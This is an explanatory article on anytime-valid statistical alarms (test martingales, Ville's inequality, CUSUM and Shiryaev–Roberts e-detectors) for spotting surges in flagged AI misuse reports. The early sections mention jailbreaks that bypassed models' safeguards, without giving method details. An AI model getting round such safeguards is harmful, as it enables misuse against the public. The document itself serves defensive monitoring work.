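# Anytime-Valid Alarms for Surges in AI Misuse Reports: Test Martingales and the Assumptions That Abuse Data Breaks

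## The stream of reports and what an alarm should promise

Companies that run large AI models watch for misuse, such as attempts to write malware, partly by counting reports of it. Classifiers, users, reviewers and outside researchers flag conversations as possible misuse, and the rate of flags can jump when somebody finds a new way around a model's safeguards. Noticing such a jump soon after it happens is a problem statisticians call sequential change detection. An anytime-valid alarm does this with a limit on false alarms that holds however often the operator checks the data. One way to build such an alarm is with a test martingale, a running score of evidence that behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets that something has changed.

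### Counting flagged reports

A flagged report is one conversation or complaint that a person or a classifier has marked as possible misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its safety classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Flags therefore arrive even on quiet days, and the operator has to look for a departure from their normal level, called the baseline.

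The operator can count flags per hour, or divide that count by the number of conversations in the hour. Suppose a service handles 200,000 conversations an hour and 20 of them are flagged, a share of one in 10,000. If a product launch doubles the traffic and users behave as before, the count rises to 40 but the share stays the same. The share is therefore the better guide to whether users' behaviour has changed, though the count is closer to what reviewers, and possibly victims, have to deal with.

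Companies already publish some totals, but these are far too coarse for an alarm. Anthropic reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The second figure is nearly eight times the first, but two half-year totals don't show which month the rise began, let alone which hour.

Hours can matter because jailbreaks, the prompting techniques that get round a model's safeguards, turn up quickly. At least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5 within a day of its release, according to the trade outlet SC Media. The consequences can come quickly too. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. By June 12 the US government had learned of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, and had imposed export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then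 disabled the model for all users. (That episode started with a research report and involved no known surge in misuse, and Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It is evidence about the pace of events, and not much evidence about harm.)

Defenders can also act on an early warning. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences that see a few successful examples of a new attack and then have to stop further attempts of the same kind, and found that a small number of examples was enough to make these defences effective. Somebody has to notice those first examples, though, and a jump in flagged reports is one sign that there is something to look for.

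### Twenty reports an hour

Suppose an operator receives an average of 20 flagged reports an hour in normal times, and a new jailbreak raises that average to 30. Each hour of delay in responding then lets through about 10 extra reports' worth of misuse. The increase is hard to detect because the operator sees only the hourly counts, which vary around the average.

The standard model for this scatter is the Poisson distribution. It suits counts of events that a great many people could each cause, each with a tiny probability and without regard to one another. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k reports in an hour is

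P(N = k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so with λ = 20 the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5. Roughly 69% of normal hours bring between 16 and 24 reports. But about one normal hour in 46 brings 30 or more, which means that every other day or so an ordinary hour looks just like a typical hour of the surge. The confusion runs the other way as well: about one surge hour in 28 brings 20 reports or fewer.

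Using this formula every hour assumes that the counts are independent and stationary. Independence means that the count in one hour carries no information about the count in the next. Stationarity means that the distribution doesn't change, so the average is 20 at any time of day or year. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. For example, Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, model software event logs with a rate that varies with traffic, while the counts in separate periods stay independent.

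An expectation "given the past" is what someone would expect after reading the whole log up to now. If hourly counts are independent with a fixed average of 20, that reader expects 20 reports in the next hour, whether after a quiet night or after an hour with 35. But if one viral post tends to produce reports for a whole afternoon, a reader who has just seen 35 should expect more than 20 in the next hour, so the counts are not independent.

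### Why ordinary tests fail under constant checking

An ordinary significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the precise statement of "nothing has changed". Here it is that the count comes from a Poisson distribution with mean 20. The test rejects the null when the count is so high that it would rarely occur if the null were true, and by convention "rarely" often means 5% of the time. For a single hour the cutoff is about 28 reports. (Counts are whole numbers, so no cutoff gives exactly 5%; a normal hour reaches 28 with probability 5.2%.)

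One such test on one hour gives a false alarm one time in 20, but an operator who runs a separate test every hour has 24 chances a day to get one. At exactly 5% per test, the probability of no false alarms on a normal day is 0.95^24, or 29%, so the probability of at least one is about 71%. Over a normal week it is above 99.9%.

Pooling the data and retesting the grand total each hour also inflates the false-alarm rate. The total's distance from its expected value, measured in standard errors, fluctuates as data come in and sooner or later exceeds any fixed cutoff. Lindon and Malek point out that someone who keeps sampling until an ordinary test rejects is guaranteed to get a rejection, even when the null is true.

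That certainty assumes unlimited data, but false positives can also become much more common in finite samples. In the simulations of *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, the false-positive rate had more than doubled by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys in which people choose between made-up profiles. The surveys had no real effect, and each was tested after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Conventional tests produced far more than 5% false positives by the end, while the anytime-valid version stayed below 5%.

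Choosing where to test after seeing the data also raises the false alarm rate. An operator who notices a bump may search the log for the hour when it started, then test whether the counts differ before and after that hour. Song (2026) measured this effect in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, using sequences without any change. Thresholds that were right for one date fixed in advance gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of the sequences. When Song applied the same thresholds to the most suspicious of 73 candidate dates, the rate rose to between 30% and 51%.

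### Two guarantees and the delay that pays for them

An alarm can use only the reports that have already arrived. Statisticians call the time of the first alarm a stopping time if, at every hour, you can tell from the log up to that hour whether the alarm has gone off. The first hour with 36 or more reports is a stopping time, but the last normal hour before the surge is not, because identifying it requires data from later hours.

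Call the moment of the first alarm T. An operator can ask for two different things about T in the case where nothing ever changes:

- A long average run length. This is the expected value of T, so a run length of 1,000 hours means that the first false alarm comes after about six weeks on average.
- A small false-alarm probability. This is the chance that T ever arrives at all, over the entire life of the alarm.

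Either guarantee makes detection slower. Detection delay is the time from the start of a surge to the alarm, usually averaged over the cases in which no false alarm came first. Some authors use a stricter version, which averages the delay under the least favourable history before the surge.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) illustrates these quantities with a basketball example. Its detector monitored the points difference in the Cleveland Cavaliers' games for a lasting improvement, and had to have an average run length of at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. It still raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team.

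For the stream of 20 reports an hour, the trade-off is easy to work out for the crudest rule, which raises the alarm in the first hour when the count reaches some cutoff. The Poisson formula gives the following results, where the delay is the number of hours from the start of a surge that raises the rate to 30 an hour, including the hour that sets off the alarm.

| Cutoff (reports in one hour) | Chance of a false alarm in a normal hour | Average run length | Average delay |
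|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5.2% | 19 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 32 | 0.81% | 5 days | 2.6 hours |
| 36 | 0.080% | 52 days | 6.4 hours |
| 40 | 0.0053% | 2.1 years | 22 hours |

With the cutoff at 36, the probability of at least one false alarm in a normal year is 99.9%. Song points out that independent tests with a fixed chance of a false alarm will eventually raise one with probability one, however small that chance is. The cutoff might still be a decent compromise for some operators.

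A requirement on the false-alarm probability is much stricter than one on the average run length. If the probability is below one, the alarm has some chance of never sounding, which makes the average run length infinite. To meet this requirement, the operator has to spread a fixed allowance for error over an unlimited future, so detecting surges that start late takes stronger evidence. The extra delay can be modest. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that for one of their detectors it grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change.

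Even an alarm with a long average run length can often give false alarms early on. One that goes off in the first hour nine times out of ten, and otherwise waits 10,000 hours, has an average run length of just over 1,000 hours and is useless. Saha and Ramdas's detectors rule this out. When set for an average run length of at least A observations, they have a probability of at most m/A of raising a false alarm within the first m observations. With A = 1,000 and hourly counts, that is at most 2.4% on the first day.

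Which guarantee an operator should want depends partly on what an alarm triggers. If an analyst only spends an hour reading conversations, a false alarm every six weeks does little damage, and a long average run length seems the natural thing to ask for. If the alarm leads straight to something drastic, like suspending a model, the stricter guarantee is easier to justify. The number of streams also matters. An operator who watches 50 separate categories of misuse, each with an average run length of 1,000 hours, should expect a false alarm about every 20 hours, which is roughly the same rate as the hourly 5% test.

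In the running example, the operator wants either an average run length of at least 1,000 hours or a false-alarm probability of at most one in 1,000. Methods built on test martingales provide either guarantee if the operator raises the alarm when a suitable score of evidence reaches a threshold of b = 1,000. These methods let the operator look at the evidence at any time, but with some loss of power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that at a sample size fixed in advance, an anytime-valid test cannot be more powerful than the best test for that size, and in practice is less powerful.

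Still, the results in the table leave much room for improvement. Six hours of the surge produce about 180 reports, compared with a normal 120. That gap is more than five standard deviations, but the cutoff of 36 will often miss it because it uses only one hour's count at a time. A score that accumulates evidence across hours can use all six.

Lindon and Malek describe a case at a streaming company in which their anytime-valid test on event counts took less than a second to catch a bug that affected about 60% of devices. But the company was running an experiment, with some users on the old software and some on the new, so outside changes in traffic affected both groups. An operator counting misuse reports usually has no such comparison group. The figure of 20 an hour comes from the stream's own past, and every number in the table depends on that rate continuing to hold, even though one report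 may well prompt others. Shin and colleagues prove their guarantee on the average run length without assuming independence, so an alarm doesn't strictly need the full Poisson model, but it still needs some assumptions about the reports.

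## Betting against the baseline: test martingales and Ville's inequality

A test martingale tracks the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and, before each hour begins, bets that more reports will arrive than the baseline predicts. The odds are fair if the baseline still holds, so on average the gambler gets no richer. If the money grows to 1,000, either something very unlikely has happened or the baseline no longer holds. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this approach testing by betting, because the more money the gambler makes at the stated odds, the stronger the evidence that the odds are wrong.

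### From hourly counts to an alarm

An operator can build the alarm in four steps.

1. Write down the null hypothesis. One version is that, whatever has happened so far, the expected number of reports in the next hour is at most 20. A stricter version is that the next count comes from a Poisson distribution with mean 20.
2. Choose an increment, L. This is a formula that turns the hour's count, X, into a number that is never negative. If the null is true, the expected value of L given the past must be at most 1.
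3. Multiply the increments together. The gambler's wealth after t hours is M_t = L_1 · L_2 · … · L_t, starting from M_0 = 1.
4. Raise the alarm in the first hour when M_t reaches b = 1,000.

The increment L is what one unit of money turns into over the hour. If L is 1.4, the gambler's wealth rises by 40%, and if L is 0.8, it falls by 20%. The gambler can use a different formula for L every hour but must choose it before the hour begins.

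Statisticians say "martingale" when the expected value of each increment is exactly 1, and "supermartingale" when it may be lower. The limit on false alarms is the same for both, so this section uses "martingale" for either.

The requirement that L can't be negative matters a lot because a gambler whose wealth can't go below zero can't bet on credit. In casinos, martingaling means raising the bet after a loss to win the money back. With unlimited credit, a gambler who doubles the bet after every loss is certain to come out ahead eventually, even in a fair game.

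### Why false alarms stay rare

Given everything up to hour t − 1, the wealth M_(t−1) is a known number, so under the null

E[M_t | past] = M_(t−1) · E[L_t | past] ≤ M_(t−1).

On average, then, the wealth doesn't rise in any hour. Since it starts at 1, its expected value is at most 1 after any number of hours.

Now let T be the first hour when the wealth reaches b, and suppose that the gambler stops betting at that point and keeps the money. This is a legal strategy too. It amounts to using L = 1 in every hour after T, and the log always shows whether T has come yet. So the expected wealth under this strategy is still at most 1. But by hour t the gambler has at least b if T has come, and at least 0 if it hasn't, so the expected wealth is at least b · P(T ≤ t). Therefore

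b · P(T ≤ t) ≤ 1, which gives P(T ≤ t) ≤ 1/b.

The chance of a false alarm by time t is at most 1/b for every t, so the chance of ever having one is also at most 1/b.

This is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in his 1939 thesis. He thought of it as a theorem about gamblers' ruin: a gambler who starts with one unit and tries to win the casino's whole capital in a fair game will probably go broke first. With b = 1,000, the operator has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever seeing a false alarm. The inequality covers all hours at once, so this bound still holds if the operator checks every minute or searches the log afterwards for the moment when the wealth peaked.

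Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, used the inequality to decide when a prediction program needs retraining. They trained programs to predict the quality scores of white wines, then fed them red wines. For one program, the test martingales began to climb steeply soon after the switch and reached around 10^70. An alarm at 100 would have limited the chance of a false alarm to 1%, or to 3% for an operator who watches three such martingales and reacts to any of them.

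Ville's inequality usually overstates the chance of a false alarm a little. The proof treats the gambler's wealth as exactly b when it crosses the threshold, but wealth changes in hourly jumps and tends to land above b. The jumps are large for the likelihood-ratio bet described next, so with b = 1,000 the actual chance of a false alarm is about 0.03%, compared with the bound of 0.1%.

### Two ways to bet on a surge

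If the gambler knows exactly what a surge looks like, the natural increment is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the count under the surge divided by its probability under the null. With Poisson rates of 30 and 20, the factorials cancel:

L = [e^(−30) · 30^X / X!] / [e^(−20) · 20^X / X!] = 1.5^X · e^(−10).

Each report multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and each hour divides it by e^10, or about 22,000. The gambler breaks even at 24.7 reports per hour. An hour with 30 reports multiplies the wealth by 8.7, while an hour with 20 reduces it to 15% of its previous value.

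The odds are fair if L has mean 1, so we need the expected value of 1.5^X. For a Poisson count X with mean r, the expected value of c^X is e^(r(c − 1)). With r = 20 and c = 1.5, this is e^10. The factor e^(−10) in L cancels it, so L has mean 1.

Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, derive a general version of this martingale for events such as crash reports and customer support calls. Their version runs in continuous time, so an operator can update the wealth after every report rather than at the end of the hour.

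A simpler increment is the linear bet,

L = 1 + λ(X/20 − 1),

where λ is now the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, and no longer a Poisson average. The gambler keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the money in a pocket and spends the rest on tickets that pay X/20 per unit. If the expected count is 20, the expected payout is 1, and so L has mean 1 whatever the value of λ.

Suppose that four hours bring 28, 33, 25 and 31 reports, all below a single-hour cutoff of 36. The likelihood-ratio bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3.9, 29, 1.15 and 13, so the wealth reaches about 1,700 and raises the alarm in the fourth hour. The linear bet with λ = 1 multiplies it by 1.4, 1.65, 1.25 and 1.55, so it reaches only about 4.5.

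The usual way to compare bets is by their average log growth. Because wealth is multiplied by L each hour, its logarithm after many hours is close to the number of hours times the average of log L. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, credit Kelly (1956) and Breiman (1961) with proving that maximising this average is the best long-run policy in repeated favourable games.

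For the likelihood ratio during a surge to 30 an hour, the average is

30 · ln 1.5 − 10 ≈ 2.16.

This number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two Poisson distributions, the average evidence per observation, in natural-log units, that distinguishes them. No other fair bet against a Poisson baseline of 20 grows faster when the true mean is 30. For the linear bet, averaging log L over the Poisson probabilities gives about 0.39 with λ near 1 and 0.22 with λ = 0.5.

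The alarm sounds when log wealth reaches ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Dividing this by the growth rates gives a first estimate of the delay, which is 3.2 hours for the likelihood ratio, 18 hours for the linear bet near λ = 1 and 32 hours at λ = 0.5. The likelihood ratio's average delay is actually closer to 4 hours, because the wealth overshoots the threshold and the operator must wait for the hour to end. Updating with every report reduces that average to about 3.3 hours. According to *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023), the ratio of the log threshold to the KL divergence also sets the scale of the shortest average delay possible for any test with the same limit on false alarms.

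The linear bet is very slow, slower even than the crude cutoff of 36 reports, which took 6.4 hours on average, though the cutoff's guarantee is far weaker and holds only if the counts are Poisson. The linear bet is slow because it is a bet on a tiny surge. Multiplying X/20 by the Poisson probability of X gives the probability distribution of an ordinary hour's count plus exactly one extra report. Against a Poisson baseline, the linear bet with λ = 1 is therefore the likelihood ratio for a surge from 20 reports an hour to 21. With smaller values of λ, the extra report arrives only with probability λ. Such a bet grows slowly even when the real surge is large.

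Setting λ to exactly 1 also means that an hour with no reports would take the wealth to zero, and no later bet could restore it. Ramdas and Grünwald's survey calls this betting the farm. A Poisson count with mean 20 is zero about twice in a billion hours, but a broken logging system could easily produce an empty hour. Capping λ at 0.95 preserves 5% of the wealth after an empty hour and lowers the growth rate during the surge only from 0.39 to 0.37.

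All these delays are calculated for a surge that starts when the betting starts. In normal hours the likelihood-ratio bet loses money quickly (its average log growth at 20 reports an hour is −1.89), so practical detectors keep restarting the bet, as Vovk and colleagues explain.

### When nobody knows the size of the surge

A real operator doesn't know in advance how big the next surge will be, and a wrong guess can delay the alarm or keep it from sounding. If the gambler bets on 30 an hour and the rate rises only to 25, log wealth grows by about 0.14 an hour, and reaching 1,000 takes around 50 hours. A gambler who had bet on 25 would need about 12 hours. If the rate rises only to 24, log wealth falls on average with the bet on 30, and the alarm will probably never sound.

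One solution is to split the stake. The gambler could put a third of it on a surge to 25, a third on 30 and a third on 40, using for each rate r the increment

L = (r/20)^X · e^(−(r − 20)).

The total wealth is the average of three test martingales, which is itself a test martingale as long as the gambler chooses the shares in advance. The best of the three bets starts with only a third of the money, so in the worst case the gambler ends up with a third of what that bet would have earned with all of it. The difference is 1.1 in log wealth, which a surge to 30 makes up in about half an hour.

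The gambler can also spread the stake over a continuous range of rates. Lindon and Kallus weight the ratio r/20 by a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/φ, where the operator chooses φ. The integral then has a closed form. If N reports have arrived in t hours, the wealth is

M_t = φ^φ · Γ(φ + N) · e^(20t) / [Γ(φ) · (φ + 20t)^(φ + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial: Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. Take φ = 10, and suppose that every hour brings exactly 30 reports. The wealth is then about 670 after four hours and 5,200 after five, so the alarm sounds in the fifth hour. The likelihood ratio that assumes 30 from the start reaches 660 after three hours and 5,700 after four. Not knowing the size of the surge therefore costs about one hour.

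This mixture bets on decreases as well as increases, so a long quiet spell would also set off the alarm. An operator who cares only about surges can bet only on rates above 20, although the formula is then less simple. Lindon and Kallus also prove that their mixture eventually detects any lasting change in the average rate, even if the new rate keeps fluctuating.

The gambler could also estimate the surge from earlier hours. Before each hour, the gambler would set r to the average of the last six counts, or to 20 if that average is lower. When r is 20, the increment is 1, which is the same as not betting that hour. A poor estimate slows the alarm but doesn't make the bet unfair, because r is fixed before the hour begins and L has mean 1 for every fixed r.

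Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, choose λ for linear bets in the same way and require it to depend only on earlier observations. Suppose the gambler instead looks at the hour's count first, then picks λ = 1 if it is above 20 and λ = 0 otherwise. The increment then never falls below 1, and its expected value in a normal hour is about 1.09. The wealth would pass 1,000 after about four days on average, even without a surge.

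There is a subtler trap in using the raw average of past counts. If the first hour happened to bring no reports, the estimated rate would be zero, and a gambler who bets on a rate of zero loses everything when the next report arrives. Ramdas and colleagues recommend smoothing the estimate a little to avoid this. (The floor at 20 in the rule above has the same effect.)

The gambler has less to estimate with the linear bet. If the counts during a surge are still roughly Poisson, a value of λ near 1 is best for any surge that raises the average above about 21 an hour. Smaller values make sense mainly when the counts are much more scattered than Poisson counts would be.

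### Independence and the conditional mean

The proof of Ville's inequality uses only the facts that each increment is nonnegative and that its expected value given the past is at most 1, so it doesn't require independence. Similarly, *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2025) notes that evidence multiplied across observations remains valid as long as the conditional distribution of each new observation, given the earlier ones, satisfies the null.

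What the operator has to assume about the reports therefore depends on the increment. For the linear bet, if the expected next count given the past is m, then

E[L | past] = 1 + λ(m/20 − 1),

which is at most 1 whenever m is at most 20. The rest of the distribution doesn't matter. For the likelihood ratio, the operator needs the expected value of 1.5^X given the past to be at most e^10. Since 1.5^X grows exponentially, this depends heavily on how often very high counts occur. In practice the operator has to trust the whole conditional distribution.

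| Increment | Assumption that makes it valid | Average log growth at 30 an hour | Average time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, 1.5^X · e^(−10) | Given the past, each count is Poisson with mean at most 20 | 2.16 | 4 hours |
| Linear bet, λ near 1 | Given the past, each count has mean at most 20 | 0.39 | 18 hours |
| Linear bet, λ = 0.5 | Given the past, each count has mean at most 20 | 0.22 | 32 hours |

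A few made-up streams show how different these assumptions are from independence:

- Before each hour, a coin toss sets the rate to 15 or 25. The counts are independent with mean 20, so the linear bet is valid. But they are more scattered than a Poisson count, and the expected value of the likelihood ratio is 6.1, far above 1.
- After any hour with more than 20 reports, the next hour brings either 5 or 35, with equal chances. Now the counts are dependent. The conditional mean is still 20, so the linear bet remains valid, but after a busy hour the expected value of the likelihood ratio is 33.
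- After any busy hour, the operator bans some accounts, and the next count is Poisson with mean 15. The counts are dependent again, but both bets are valid, because the rate never goes above 20.
- The counts are independent Poisson, with a mean of 15 at night and 25 during the day. They average 20 over the day, but both bets fail, since anyone with a clock should expect 25 reports in a daytime hour.

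Independence is thus neither necessary nor sufficient. A long-run average of 20 isn't enough either, which becomes a problem when reports come in clusters or the baseline drifts.

Clerico (2026) proves in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* that no other bet can beat the linear one without further assumptions. For any valid evidence process for nonnegative data whose conditional mean is at most 1 (here X/20), there is a product of linear bets, with each λ between 0 and 1 chosen from past data, that is at least as large at every hour for every possible sequence of counts. An alarm based on that product never sounds later than one based on the original process. The product depends on the process it has to match, so the theorem doesn't identify a best way to choose λ. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) explains that linear bets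 are also the only ones worth considering for bounded data, so a ceiling on the hourly count wouldn't help much.

An operator who wants a faster alarm therefore has to assume more about the reports, but perhaps not the full Poisson model. Clerico's theorem also covers joint limits on the mean and the variance. Suppose that, given the past, the mean count is at most 20 and the average squared distance from 20 is also at most 20, as it is for a Poisson count. Then the operator can use

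L = ½ · (1 + (X − 20)/√20)².

The square is never negative, and it expands to ½ + (X − 20)/√20 + (X − 20)²/40. Under these two assumptions, its expected value is at most ½ + 0 + ½ = 1. During a surge to 30 an hour with Poisson counts, the average log growth is about 1.5, so the alarm comes after roughly five hours. So most of the likelihood ratio's speed comes from knowing how widely the counts vary.

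However, the quadratic bet also gains wealth on very low counts, and an hour with no reports multiplies the wealth by 6. The assumption about squared distances rules out frequent hours like that, but a logging failure or a quiet holiday would violate it. The linear bet loses wealth in such hours, which does not raise the risk of false alarms.

How much to assume depends on the data. If hourly counts in past logs vary no more than Poisson counts do, giving up the likelihood ratio adds 14 hours of delay for very little benefit. If they vary more than that, or unpredictably, the likelihood ratio's four-hour delay comes without a reliable limit on false alarms.

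### E-processes and hidden martingales

Sometimes the operator doesn't know the baseline rate. The null might then be that reports arrive at some constant Poisson rate. A single bet is hard to design for this null, because a bet that is fair at a rate of 20 may heavily favor the gambler at a rate of 40.

The solution is to imagine one gambler for each possible baseline, all betting on the same stream, and to record only the smallest wealth among them. If the null is true, one of them is betting against the true rate, and that gambler's expected wealth is at most 1 whenever the operator stops. The smallest wealth can't exceed that gambler's, so its expected value is also at most 1, even though it need not be a test martingale.

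Statisticians call a score like this an e-process, meaning a nonnegative process whose expected value under the null is at most 1 at any stopping time. Every test martingale is an e-process. The limit on false alarms also holds for e-processes, because the operator can choose to stop at the first crossing of b.

A common method, universal inference, divides the likelihood of the data under a chosen alternative by the highest likelihood under any distribution in the null. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits it to Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan. If a surge in misuse reports is already under way when monitoring starts, a constant 30 reports an hour fits the null, so the operator needs some normal hours in the log to detect the surge.

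For some null hypotheses, only e-processes work. One example is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. No test martingale based on the full data can gain power against this null, as Clerico notes, but suitable e-processes can. For the conditional-mean null, the theorem about linear bets implies that e-processes have no advantage over test martingales.

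Any alarm that keeps its false-alarm probability below 1/b corresponds to an e-process that crosses b, but that e-process can be trivial. For example, it can be a score that stays at 0 until the alarm sounds and then jumps to b, so an analyst can't use it to see how close the alarm is to sounding. Ram and Ramdas build a more useful score from a family of alarms with increasingly strict limits on the false-alarm probability, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The score is a weighted count of the alarms that have sounded. With equal weights, its log growth rate tends to zero. If stricter alarms get suitably larger weights, the score grows at the best possible rate, provided the alarms themselves are asymptotically optimal.

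Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, call a procedure admissible if no other valid procedure is always at least as good and sometimes better. They prove that every admissible anytime-valid test relies on nonnegative martingales, whether or not its designers intended this. They also show that each of these martingales is a likelihood ratio against some implied alternative, just as the linear bet is a bet on one extra report.

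When the null is a single distribution, the hidden martingale is easy to find. It is the probability under the null, recomputed each hour from the log so far, that the alarm will ever sound. Under the null, this probability doesn't change on average from one hour to the next, because each hour's value already accounts for what the next hour's data could be. It equals 1 once the alarm has sounded. Dividing it by its starting value gives a test martingale.

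A crude rule raises the alarm if any of the next 24 hours brings 36 or more reports. Under the Poisson baseline, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.9%. The hidden martingale starts at 1 and falls slowly, reaching about one half after 12 hours without an alarm, because fewer chances for an alarm remain. If an hour brings 36 or more reports, the martingale jumps to about 52, which is 1 divided by 1.9%.

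## From one test to a change detector: restarting the bet

A surge may come after weeks of normal traffic, and by then the gambler who has been betting on one since the first hour is almost broke. Each normal hour costs the likelihood-ratio bet about 1.89 in log wealth. After 1,000 normal hours, or six weeks, log wealth has fallen to about −1,891, which means that the original stake of 1 has shrunk to 10^−821. A surge to 30 reports an hour restores only 2.16 an hour, so the alarm sounds after

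(1,891 + 6.9) / 2.16 ≈ 877 hours,

or more than five weeks. (Software that stores the wealth itself instead of its logarithm would round it to zero after about 400 normal hours, and then no surge could ever set off the alarm.)

The linear bet is delayed less because it loses little in normal hours, about 0.026 an hour with λ near 1 and 0.006 with λ = 0.5. It takes about 85 hours to detect the same late surge with λ near 1, and 61 with λ = 0.5. So the bet that is fastest when the surge starts in the first hour is by far the slowest when it starts six weeks later.

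If the operator resets the wealth to 1 every midnight, a surge that starts at 6 p.m. doesn't trigger the alarm until about 4 a.m., because the likelihood-ratio bet is already down 34 log units when the surge starts. More frequent resets shorten that delay but also interrupt bets that are gaining wealth. The standard methods avoid this tradeoff by starting a new bet every hour and letting the old ones run.

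### A new gambler every hour

Suppose a new gambler arrives at the start of each hour with a stake of 1, and all the gamblers use the same increments. Whenever a surge starts, one of them has just arrived and has lost nothing yet. The operator can track the gamblers' wealth in two ways.

One is to watch the richest gambler. This is the CUSUM method (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The richest gambler after hour t is either the one who was richest before or the newcomer, so the score M follows the recursion

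M_t = L_t · max(M_(t−1), 1), starting from M_0 = 0.

The other is to add up everybody's money. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts method, after papers by Albert Shiryaev (1963) and S. W. Roberts (1966). The total before the hour is M_(t−1), the newcomer adds 1, and the hour multiplies all of it by L_t:

M_t = L_t · (M_(t−1) + 1), again starting from M_0 = 0.

Either way, the operator stores one number, however many gamblers there are. Suppose two ordinary hours, with 18 and 22 reports, come before the four busy hours used earlier. The likelihood-ratio bet then gives these scores.

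| Hour | Reports | One test martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.023 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.088 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 33 | 2.6 | 114 | 184 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.0 | 130 | 212 |
| 6 | 31 | 39 | 1,700 | 2,790 |

Two ordinary hours are enough to keep the single martingale far below 1,000 in hour 6, when both of the other scores cross it.

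### Why the average run length is at least b

These scores aren't test martingales. In normal times the Shiryaev–Roberts total grows by 1 an hour on average, because somebody brings in a new stake every hour, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Shin and colleagues introduced a weaker requirement that such scores do meet. An e-detector is a nonnegative score M for which, when nothing has changed,

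E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ.

In words, whatever rule the operator uses to stop, the expected score at that moment is at most the expected number of hours elapsed.

For the Shiryaev–Roberts score, this follows from adding up the gamblers' expected wealth. Before hour j begins, the operator knows whether monitoring will still be running in that hour, and so whether gambler j will play. If gambler j plays, their expected wealth at the time of stopping, given what is known before hour j, is at most 1, because the bets are fair or worse. Gambler j therefore contributes at most P(τ ≥ j) to the expected total. Summing these probabilities over all j gives exactly E[τ]. CUSUM is also an e-detector, because the richest gambler's wealth can't exceed the total.

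The guarantee takes one more line. Let T be the first hour when the score reaches b. If there is some chance that T never comes, the average run length is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the score at T is at least b, so

b ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T].

An alarm at b = 1,000 therefore has an average run length of at least 1,000 hours. Like Ville's inequality, the argument doesn't require independent counts.

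For some e-detectors this bound is exact. Shin and colleagues give the example of gamblers who never bet, so that L = 1 in every hour. The Shiryaev–Roberts score then equals the number of hours elapsed and sets off the alarm at hour 1,000, while CUSUM stays at 1. With real bets the scores overshoot the threshold, and false alarms are rarer than the guarantee requires. For the likelihood ratio and exactly Poisson counts, a standard approximation gives an average run length at b = 1,000 of roughly 3,400 hours for Shiryaev–Roberts and 5,200 for CUSUM. With the linear bet near λ = 1, the average is about seven weeks for Shiryaev–Roberts and several years for CUSUM.

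An operator who trusted the Poisson model could get a faster alarm by lowering the CUSUM threshold until the run length fell to 1,000 hours. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for its run length when the data are independent and the distributions before and after the change are both known. But calculating the lower threshold requires a full model of normal traffic. For operators without one, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts with the threshold at b, because at equal thresholds it never raises an alarm later than CUSUM and the same guarantee covers both.

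The operator can still split the stake between surges to 25, 30 and 40, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The operator keeps one Shiryaev–Roberts score for each surge size and raises the alarm when the average of the three scores reaches b. If the operator used the largest score instead of the average, the guarantee would in general no longer hold.

### False alarms in the first week

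The limit on early false alarms that Saha and Ramdas proved for their own detectors holds for every e-detector. In August 2026, Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proved that an e-detector with threshold b satisfies

P(T ≤ t) ≤ t/b

for every hour t when nothing has changed. With b = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 16.8% in the first week.

The proof resembles the one for the average run length. Suppose the operator stops at the alarm or at hour t, whichever comes first. The expected score at that moment is at least b · P(T ≤ t), because the score is at least b if the alarm has sounded and can't be negative otherwise. The expected score is also at most the expected number of hours elapsed, which is at most t.

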